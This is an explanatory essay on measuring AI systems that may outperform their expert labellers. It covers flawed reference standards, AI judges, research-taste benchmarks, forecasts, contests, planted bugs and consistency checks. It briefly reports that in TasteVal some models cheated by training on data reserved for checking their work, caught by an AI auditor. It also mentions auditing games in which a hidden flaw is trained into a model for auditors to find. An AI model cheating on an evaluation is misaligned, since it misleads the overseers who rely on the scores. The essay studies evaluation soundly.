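Re-checking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the score can only rise. The FDA points out that even deciding the disputes by coin flip would raise it. In this example, about half of the nine disputes would go in the new test's favour, lifting agreement to around 98%.

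Hawkins and colleagues add that the corrected figures aren't always further from the truth than the originals, because errors in the existing test often make a new test look worse than it is. The two biases may partly cancel, but researchers can't tell whether they have.

A 2019 review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that experts typically advise against revising the standard by retesting only disputed samples, yet the practice persists. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third on the disputed samples, and took the majority result as the new standard. If the first two tests agreed on a wrong result, it became the standard. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* uses a more careful method. A third test supported the new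 test in 55 of 86 disputes, but the researchers reported this separately and didn't change any results.

AI evaluators run the same risk when they review only the cases that a system "got wrong". System A disagrees with 30 labels, all of which are random slips. A careful reviewer would correct all 30, raising System A's score from 97% to 100%, but would never check the 50 lesions that both System A and the panel missed. The audits of coding benchmarks had a similar gap where they examined only tasks that a model had failed.

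A reviewer with the same training as the panel would uphold its labels on the 50 lesions, leaving System B at 95%, but one who can recognise the lesion would raise System B to 100%, level with System A. The evaluators could then separate the two systems by applying each correction to both. System A's score would fall to 95% because it had agreed with the panel on those lesions. This depends on having a system in the comparison that doesn't share the panel's mistake.

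### Sampling the agreements

The more general remedy is to re-check some of the cases where the system and the judges agree, as well as those where they disagree. The FDA says that unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity require this, along with a third test good enough to serve as a reference standard.

Evaluators needn't re-check everything. Hawkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 3,000 patients take a new test and an existing one. The researchers pick 200 patients at random from each of the four combinations of results and give them a perfect but expensive test:

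| New test | Existing test | Patients | Share of the 200 who are ill | Estimated number ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test found an estimated 1,950 of the 2,040 patients who are ill, a sensitivity of 95.6% with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Using the existing test as the reference would have put the sensitivity at 90%. This design took 800 perfect tests, while testing randomly chosen patients would have taken about 1,450 to reach the same precision.

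For System A, evaluators could re-check all 30 disagreements and a random 200 of the 970 agreements. They would find about 10 missed lesions among the 200, which implies about 50 in all and an accuracy close to 95%, give or take three points. A sample of only 50 agreements would contain no missed lesions about 7% of the time.

Reviewers should not know which cases are in dispute or which answer came from the system. If they see only disputed cases, they know that somebody thinks the label is wrong, and they may be too ready to change it or too eager to defend a colleague. Mixing in undisputed cases hides which ones are in dispute. Blinding doesn't give reviewers new knowledge, though. If no radiologist recognises the lesion, the sampled cases need a biopsy or some other test that can reveal it.

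### AI models as judges

Experts are slow and expensive, and AI models may now outperform them at some tasks. These are reasons to use models as judges, but agreement among the models is not enough to show that their judgments are accurate.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested how well this works. It evaluated AI-generated research questions in astronomy by what later papers did with them. Seven raters labelled 90 questions as answered, partly addressed, raised again but still open, or not addressed. Two raters were human (a non-expert and a professional annotation team) and five were AI models.

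| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Checking the models only against each other would have made them look about three times as reliable as comparing them with people did. However, the low agreement with people doesn't show that the models were wrong. There were only two human raters, and Mao concludes that the label definitions were too vague for anyone to apply consistently. If the models were more accurate than the people, they would also agree more with each other than with the people.

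Lehner's first step would support that flattering reading. The two newest models gave the same label on 67 of 90 questions, which implies, by his formula, that each was right about 86% of the time. The human raters agreed on a little over 40%, which implies that each was right about 60% of the time. But the formula assumes independent errors, and language models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

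Mao also ran a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. He gave the main judge model each question with papers retrieved for a different question, so the right label was almost always "not addressed". The model still labeled the papers as addressing the question in 20% of cases, compared with 74% for the correct papers. It could distinguish relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but it labeled too many irrelevant papers as relevant.

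### How many true labels an AI judge can save

A judge that is less accurate than the systems it judges can rank them in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One system is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and another on the same 80 and 15 more. The first agrees with the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong. The second agrees on only 85, so it ranks lower despite being more accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every system is right wherever the judge is right. The effect was less extreme on four-option questions, but Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, still badly misranked ten leading models.

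A judge whose verdicts are right 95% of the time can still rank two systems in the wrong order, because its mistakes could raise one system's score by five points and lower the other's by five. Without further assumptions, its ranking is certain to be right only when the systems' true scores are more than ten points apart.

One remedy is to correct for the judge's known error rates, as with unreliable coding tests. If a system's true accuracy is a, and the judge approves a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, it will approve a × t + (1 − a) × f of all the system's answers. If t is 90%, f is 20% and the judge approves 76% of the answers, the system's accuracy is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds both rates into its estimates, and has an extension for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of output. This variation matters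 because a system's wrong answers may be unusually persuasive. If the judge approved 40% of this system's wrong answers instead of 20%, the same 76% approval rate would imply an accuracy of 72%.

Another remedy is to measure the judge's bias separately for each system. The judge scores thousands of answers, and evaluators obtain true labels for a small random sample of the same kind of answers. If the judge approves 87% of the sample but 94% are right, evaluators add seven percentage points to the judge's approval rate across the thousands of answers. The resulting estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge does little to reduce the number of true labels needed.

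Dorner and colleagues calculate how many it can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The best possible correction is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of true labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, ρ² is provably at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 2. Evaluators who would need 1,000 true labels without the judge still need at least 500 with it, even if it scores millions of answers.

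The saving is often smaller. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge flags 45 of the 50 wrong answers but also 95 of the right ones, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Here ρ² is about 0.25, so evaluators would still need about 750 of the 1,000 true labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

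The limit applies to any judge, human or AI, that is less accurate than the system. A more accurate judge can save more. If it makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the factor can be as high as 20. A judge can be that accurate when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

The method also needs true labels for the small sample. If evaluators use experts' opinions as the labels, they correct the AI judge to match the experts, and the result is again an estimate of agreement with them. With the radiologists' labels, System A would still score about 97%.

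## Measures that still work above the experts' level

Correcting for a judge's errors requires true labels, and for some tasks the only labels available are expert opinions. Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem by testing the same ability in a different way, but the choice of test can completely change the result.

### One ability, several scores

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results. Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether AI models have it. The best model on one fell well short of human researchers, while the best model on the other beat them.

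*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as people do. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety projects, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their scores in pairs, then revised them. Each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals is labelled with the preference of one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%.

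Even the 60% may be partly luck. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60%. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. Because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, they provide less information than 92 unrelated pairs would, but they are probably still enough to show that models agree with the labels less often than researchers do.

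Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, scored the results of experiments instead. Each of their eight tasks sets an open-ended problem in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test plans experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The score comes from hidden test data. Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure is

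compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

where both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours of computing and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed enormously between tasks, but it lies above 1, so this is reasonable evidence that the model beat these experts. For Fable 5.1, the figure on the seven tasks it agreed to attempt was 1.68, with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, which leaves the question open.

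### Why the TASTE labels may still be right

TASTE and TasteVal test different skills. TASTE tests whether a model can judge which project is worth doing, without any feedback. TasteVal gives the model the problem and lets it learn from a series of experiments. A model could easily do well on TasteVal and poorly on TASTE, so these results don't necessarily show that the TASTE labels are wrong, or that models score badly there because they judge proposals better than the researchers do. Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, while on four of the TasteVal tasks its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the experts.

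Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the low TASTE scores either. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with the same probability. Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher picks it about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would score 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right on only about 64% of pairs.

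A model that scores 60% could be the better judge only if the researchers shared many mistakes. That is possible, because all ten came through two organisations in one small field, but neither benchmark tests it. To test it, someone would have to carry out the proposed projects and see which ones succeeded.

Some of the models' disagreement with the labels arose because the models gave too much weight to the question that had prompted each proposal. Both the models and the researchers who wrote the scores were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

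In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to a colleague. Another calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

### Matching the future, and beating a professor

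*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models' proposals matched what researchers went on to publish. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. Another AI model compared these with human papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

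*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) objects to scoring ideas against later papers because this rewards a model for recovering the one path that research happened to take. Zhong and colleagues examined this concern in a blind review of 96 proposals and 96 papers. For expected success, reviewers gave an average of 47 out of 100 to proposals that matched no paper and 54 to those that matched one, so the unmatched ideas don't look like neglected opportunities. But a model's match rate poorly predicted its quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the lowest overall rating, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and got the highest of the six models. The review included only 16 proposals per model, and its ratings are opinions about ideas that nobody had tried.

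*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a test in which models propose studies of American politics. In blind comparisons, doctoral students and AI graders judged the proposals against condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models from 2026 won more often than they lost. The graders still mostly preferred Snyder's choice of question, but the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, so their votes on questions may not measure quality at all. The votes on design are more useful, though a proposal can look better on paper than a published study that had to work with real data.

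### Proofs and experiments

Epoch AI, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), advises benchmark designers to give up at least one of four features of older benchmarks: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. Designers who give up the last one need a way to recognise a good answer that no expert could have produced.

Evaluating a system above the experts' level is easiest when checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if no mathematician could have found the two factors. Similarly, a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Baig and colleagues cite mathematics as a field with clear measures of success, and give the example of an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete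 geometry. If evaluators had scored that model against the expectations of mathematicians who thought the conjecture was true, they would have marked it down.

A proof checker checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed in. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to type "greater than 2". A system can disprove the typed statement at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, and the checker will accept the disproof. A person who understands the original question still has to check that the formal version matches it.

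Experiments need a goal that evaluators can measure and a way to prevent cheating. Cheating is a particular concern with systems that may exceed the experts, because a surprisingly high score could come from a discovery or from a trick. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on data that models were supposed to use only for checking their work. An AI auditor reviewed every run, and people confirmed the violations it reported. Jaffe and Sherburn found no violations in the final submissions of the newest leading models.

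Researchers often have to decide what progress would look like, and a benchmark with a clear score removes that part of the job. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring rule from the model on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to establish the drop statistically. The experts had worked with the scoring rule, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would beat the model if the rule were hidden from both.

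A good score is also weak evidence of how the model got it. An AI reviewer found no wholly new components in a sample of 540 final submissions by models, but the experts hadn't invented any either. Jaffe and Sherburn did find one weakness in the models they reviewed. The strongest experts ran an experiment several times to measure how much its results varied by chance, and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

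frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that even if AI systems take over all the research tasks with an easily checked number, people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. TASTE is an attempt to measure something closer to that decision, which is partly why its designers had to rely on opinion.

### Forecasts

A forecast can be scored against the world without asking whether an expert would have agreed. A common measure is the Brier score:

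Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or moving towards the experts' view.

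It takes many forecasts to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one system always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first system's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation of that difference across questions is about nine times as large. The evaluator would need about 340 unrelated questions before the expected lead was twice its standard error. Questions about the same election or financial crisis would add less information, because one surprise can decide many of them.

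Evaluators can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events, but the answers may then be in a model's training data. IdeaTaste faced this risk because four of its six models came out in 2026 and might have been trained on the papers whose ideas they were meant to predict. The two older models couldn't have been trained on those papers, yet they matched more of the papers' ideas, so leaked answers don't seem to explain IdeaTaste's results.

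Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on forecasts that resolve quickly, asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments. They measured each error relative to how much the scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score every time would have given an average error of 0.61. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the results varied by chance, and estimated that even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. The lower limit comes from chance in the experiments, so a model could do better than any human forecaster and still have room to improve.

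A forecast can have a clear outcome and still depend on expert opinion. *TastyBench* measures research taste by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gain citations. Citations are easy to count, but researchers decide whom to cite. A model that correctly identified a neglected breakthrough would do badly on this measure until researchers recognised it too.

### Contests between systems

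In a game such as chess, the rules decide who wins, so two systems can compete even if no person could follow their play. The results can be turned into ratings like those of human players. In the usual formula, known as Elo,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Suppose the best human player has a rating of 2,800. A system rated 3,000 should score 76% against that player, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A second system that scores 76% against the first would have a rating of about 3,200 and should score 91% against the human player, even if the two have never played.

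This arithmetic works only if one number can describe a player's strength. It fails when A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as happens when each has a style that exploits another's weakness. A contest also shows only how a system fares against the opponents it meets, and similar systems may all have a weakness that none of them exploits.

Outside games, people or AI models usually have to judge which system wins a contest between two. *Ideation Arena* (2026) includes more than 6,000 pairs of research ideas that experts compared on five qualities. Such a contest can rank two systems that are both better than the experts, provided the experts can tell which idea is better. If they share a preference for a familiar but inferior approach, the system that proposes it will win.

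Wang and colleagues make the judging more concrete by requiring each proposal to state in advance what observation would prove it wrong. Their benchmark compares proposals by four models on 200 topics, with six pairings per topic and 1,200 comparisons in total. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data, so it is unlikely to depend on a few topics, but any bias in the judges would be present in every resampling. Because the proposals state what would prove them wrong, a firmer test would be to run the proposed experiments and check which predictions hold.

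### Scales that continue past the human mark

Evaluators can also treat human performance as one point on a scale instead of its maximum. Speed benchmarks for software do this when they give extra credit for code that runs faster than the human programmer's.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra later scored 99.9%. Because scores are capped at 100%, they can hardly distinguish a better system from Astra, but the number of actions each system needs still can.

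ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% and used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on 25 public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 51.7% and 64.1% figures may cover different games, so comparing them gives only a rough sign of progress.

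The human mark on this scale represents an ordinary person, since ARC Prize didn't select people for skill at puzzles. A system could therefore beat it without beating the best human players. Marking the fastest player on each level as well as the median would allow a comparison with the best.

Scores also depend on the setup. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. A player that is efficient by this count may also be expensive. The near-perfect run cost about $19,000 in total, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

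A scale with no ceiling can still measure something that users don't much care about. The Chinese report on GPT-6.2 Astra's record also describes complaints from early testers, including Matt Shumer, who called the model basically unusable.

Some scales have a ceiling that isn't obvious. In TasteVal, once a model passes the expert's final score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score. Two models that reach it after 20 hours get the same multiplier, even if one then improves much further. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with a strong earlier model and convert the result into human units. If the earlier model is 1.1 times as efficient as the expert and a new one is twice as efficient as the earlier model, the new one gets a multiplier of 2.2. They also report a separate measure of the final result's quality that has no such ceiling.

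### Problems with the answer built in

Sometimes the evaluator can start with the answer and build the problem around it. A programmer who plants 100 bugs in a large program knows where they are without having to be good at finding bugs. The programmer can then ask experts and an AI system to look for them. If the experts find 60 and the system finds 85, the system did better on those bugs.

AI safety researchers use the same idea in auditing games, which frmsaul lists among the research tasks that are easy to score. One team trains a hidden flaw into an AI model, and another team or an AI system has to find it. The first team knows what the flaw is, even if no auditor is skilled enough to find it. Mao's test with mismatched astronomy papers also had a built-in answer, because a paper chosen for one question was very unlikely to address another.

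Planted problems may differ from real ones. A bug that someone adds in an afternoon could be easier to find than one that grew out of years of changes, and a system might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of faulty logic. People also can't plant kinds of flaws they have never thought of, even though a system better than the experts would be especially useful for finding them.

A test that uses planted bugs has an incomplete answer key, because the program may already have contained other bugs. The test gives a fair count of the planted bugs that the system and the experts each found. But if the system also reports 40 bugs that nobody planted, some may be real, and the test can't show how many are false alarms.

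### Consistency checks

An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers conflict. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such conflicts to find mistakes in systems that people can't easily grade. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

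Consistency checks need a rule that correct answers must obey. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%. If a system gives 70% and 50%, the total is 20 points too high, so the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 20 points. The evaluator knows this without knowing the true probability.

Another simple check is to change the order of two options. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two research proposals, some models changed their estimated probability that one was better by as much as 25 percentage points. As with two experts who disagree, one of the two answers must be wrong when a model switches its choice, so a model that switches on 30% of pairs can be right at most 85% of the time across both orders. This limit doesn't depend on any expert's preference.

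Consistency checks are good for finding mistakes, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a system is right. A system that always prefers the longer proposal would choose consistently, but would be wrong whenever the shorter one was better. System A, the scan reader that misses the same lesions as the radiologists, could give the same answer whenever an evaluator mirrors or slightly brightens the image, and still miss every one of those lesions. Developers could also train a system to keep its answers consistent without making them more accurate.

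### Experts with help

Experts who couldn't find an answer may still recognise a correct one when shown the evidence. Evaluators can give experts more time, tools such as a program that tests code, or an AI assistant that points out possible errors. Evaluators can also stage a debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments before the expert decides. A debate helps if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. It can fail if the flaw is too technical for the expert to follow, or if both systems make the same mistake and neither points it out.

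Discussion seems to have helped only some of the researchers in the TASTE study. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with other researchers rose from 53% for all initial judgements to 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion, but that comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. For strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but those figures rest on 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

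The recorded discussions suggest why talking has limited effect. In 17% of cases, people disagreed because someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% because someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct both. But in 23% they disagreed because they had different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work, and in 21% because they had different views of what makes a proposal valuable. An experiment might settle disagreements about expectations, though more discussion probably won't, and neither will necessarily settle disagreements about value.

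Results from medicine are mixed. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support than without it, but physicians in HealthBench who started from the newest models' replies didn't improve those replies on average.

Evaluators can check whether an AI assistant improves experts' verdicts by testing the experts on cases with known answers, with and without its help. The cases should include some that the assistant gets wrong. Suppose experts are right 70% of the time alone and the assistant is right 90% of the time. If the experts reach 90% with its help, they may just be accepting all its answers. They add something only if they catch some of its mistakes without rejecting as many of its correct answers. This matters most when the assistant resembles the system under evaluation, because the two are then likely to make the same mistakes, which the assistant's help won't reveal.

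### Matching the measure to the task

| Measure | Tasks it suits | Tasks it doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable results | Formal proofs, training AI models, writing software | Deciding which problem is worth solving |
| Forecasts | Elections, prices, results of planned experiments | Questions that won't resolve for decades |
| Direct contests | Games and other tasks where rules decide the winner | Essays or ideas, if judges can't recognise the better one |
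| Scales without a human maximum | Puzzles, speed, efficient use of resources | Work whose quality nobody can express as a number |
| Built-in answers | Finding bugs, hidden flaws or errors in data | Discovering kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of |
| Consistency checks | Probabilities, rankings, repeated judgements | Proving that an answer is correct |
| Experts with help | Long reports, legal arguments, research proposals | Mistakes that experts can't recognise even when shown them |

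## When agreement with experts is the right measure

Measuring performance above the experts' level requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion. An evaluator can check whether a task has one by asking whether every expert could be wrong. Every radiologist could miss a tumour, but a newspaper's editors can't all be wrong about whether its house style puts a comma before "and", because they decide the style.

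*Position* argues that people construct every answer key. In one example, a model sorted Martian terrain into 14 types with 74% accuracy. When researchers merged these into 5 broader types, a new model reached 92%. Neither set of types is the true one, and the better choice depends on what a mission needs. But another of the paper's examples shows the limits of this view. A catalogue of Martian craters listed a crater as "fresh" only if there were images from before and after the impact, so it probably mislabelled some fresh craters. Those labels can be wrong only if a crater's age is a fact independent of its label.

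Agreement with experts is still the right measure, or a good enough one, when experts' decisions determine which answer is correct, when a product should reproduce somebody's judgement, when experts legitimately differ, and when a system is clearly weaker than the experts.

### When experts decide what is correct

Programmers at Google must follow the company's style rules. Schwartz explains in *Style Guides and Rules* that for some rules, such as how many spaces to indent a line, the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. No number is correct until Google picks one, but after that, a system that uses a different number is wrong there, even if its code is just as readable.

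The reference population for such a task has to be the people with authority over the work. Google's C++ rules ban exceptions, a way of handling errors that is common elsewhere, so a system that agreed with most C++ programmers could break those rules. Local conventions matter too, and Schwartz says that a single file's conventions take priority over the team's, which take priority over the wider project's.

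Experts who have the authority to set a rule don't have the same authority over every reason behind it. Google bans some coding constructs because they tend to cause bugs. Its engineers decide what the rule is, but they could all be wrong about whether it prevents bugs.

Doctors have a similar but more limited authority over the legal standard of care. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a 39-year-old man who died after a cardiac arrest. His cardiologist hadn't suggested anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, and his family argued that she should have told him about them. The court held that a doctor needn't mention a treatment she considers unreasonable if a responsible body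 of medical opinion supports that judgment. It gave the example of a doctor who rules out six of ten possible treatments on this basis and has to discuss only the other four.

Even when agreement with doctors is the right measure, a majority vote would be the wrong label. Suppose 60 of 100 cardiologists would have offered a drug and 40, for sound reasons, would not. A majority label marks the 40 as wrong, although the law accepts both choices. A better label would list every choice that a responsible body of doctors supports.

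Courts also keep some power to overrule the profession. *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* (Ruck Keene, 2023) discusses the English rule that a judge may in rare cases reject professional opinion that can't withstand logical analysis. In the United States, the American Law Institute (ALI), an influential body of lawyers and judges, revised its standard for medical negligence in 2024. The new version still relies on what similar clinicians regard as competent, but it lets juries override customary practice that falls short (ALI, *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025). Many courts will continue to rely heavily on custom for now.

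The ruling that the cardiologist was not negligent doesn't show whether the drug would have helped. On that point, the UK Supreme Court's case summary records only that the lower courts found the family hadn't proved that the alleged negligence caused the death.

### When the product should reproduce a judgement

Sometimes the customer wants to know what a particular person or body will say. Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging estimates that banks submitted. If the banks could borrow at 5.2% but their estimates averaged 5.0%, a trader whose contract depended on LIBOR would need a system that predicted 5.0%. Similarly, a tool that forecasts a court's rulings should predict even the ones the court gets wrong.

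Kucharski also describes an investment firm that trains a model to interpret news articles as its economist does. To evaluate the model, the firm needs to know how consistent the economist is. Suppose she labels stories as good or bad for a company, then labels the same stories again a month later. If she gives her usual answer 90% of the time, her two sets of labels will match on 82% of stories (0.9² + 0.1²). A system that always gives her usual answer will match 90% of her labels, so it can match them more often than her own second set does.

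This score shows that the system copies the expert's judgement faithfully. If the firm invests on the system's advice, it also needs evidence that her judgement makes money.

### When experts legitimately differ

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates mistakes, such as slips of attention, from cases where people do their best and still give different, plausible answers. She calls these differences "human label variation" and avoids the word "disagreement", which implies that the answers can't all be right. For example, people may reasonably differ over whether a comment is toxic. For such tasks, she recommends comparing a system with the whole spread of human answers as well as with a single label.

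One measure she lists is cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no question where a share h of people say yes and the system predicts a share s,

cross-entropy = −h ln(s) − (1 − h) ln(1 − s)

Lower is better, and the best score comes from predicting the true share. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic:

| System's predicted share | Matches the majority label? | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 1.85 |
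| 60% | Yes | 0.67 |
| 45% | No | 0.72 |

Scoring against the majority label gives full marks to the system that wrongly predicts near-unanimity and none to the one that predicts 45%, even though 45% is much closer to the real split.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that scored systems on how well they predicted both the spread of labels for each item and the label a particular annotator would give it. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report that language models can predict individual annotators' labels effectively from examples, and that combining these predictions gives a competitive estimate of the spread.

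Evaluators still have to separate variation from error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences about AI answers. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. One way to find the errors is to ask annotators for their reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes a dataset in which a second round of judging checks whether each explanation supports the annotator's label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a whole task behaves as if annotators shared one answer or differed from each other in consistent ways.

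The choice of people matters here too. *Position* notes that OpenAI used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 with human preferences, and that OpenAI's researchers warned that the group did not represent the model's users. Matching the spread of views among those contractors wouldn't show that a system reflected the public's views.

Wide disagreement also doesn't prove that a question has several right answers. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that medical experts disagreed so much that a score could change several-fold depending on which expert the evaluators chose. But a patient either has a tumour or doesn't. If 60% of doctors miss it, a system that puts the chance of "no tumour" at 60% matches the split among doctors but favours the wrong diagnosis.

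### When the system is clearly weaker

Agreement is also a cheap and adequate proxy for accuracy while a system is well below the experts' level. A simple bound shows when that is so. True accuracy can exceed agreement by at most e, the share of wrong labels, and the labels themselves have an accuracy of 1 − e. The system is therefore certainly less accurate than the labels if

agreement < 1 − 2e

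If 5% of the expert labels are wrong, agreement with experts is the right measure for any system that scores below 90%. If 20% are wrong, it is the right measure only for systems that score below 60%. Evaluators can estimate the share of wrong labels by checking a random sample against something more reliable. They should also apply the threshold to each type of case separately, because a system that is weak overall may already beat the experts on one type.

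Even when agreement is the right measure, a single agreement figure can mislead. The FDA gives an example of two new tests that each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 patients. One is positive for 68% of the patients who tested positive on the older test, and the other for 98%. The FDA therefore asks for separate figures for agreement on positive and negative results. These figures also depend on how common the condition is. In another FDA example, the share of patients with the condition falls from 23% to 7%, and agreement on positives falls from 91% to 77%, although neither test has changed.

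### A better treatment outside the guidelines

Some tasks involve both a factual question and a standard that experts set. Suppose a trial shows that, for one type of cancer patient, a lower dose than the guidelines recommend works equally well with half the side effects. A system that recommends the lower dose disagrees with the guidelines but is right about what helps the patient. But other doctors and the courts decide whether a doctor may reasonably follow that recommendation.

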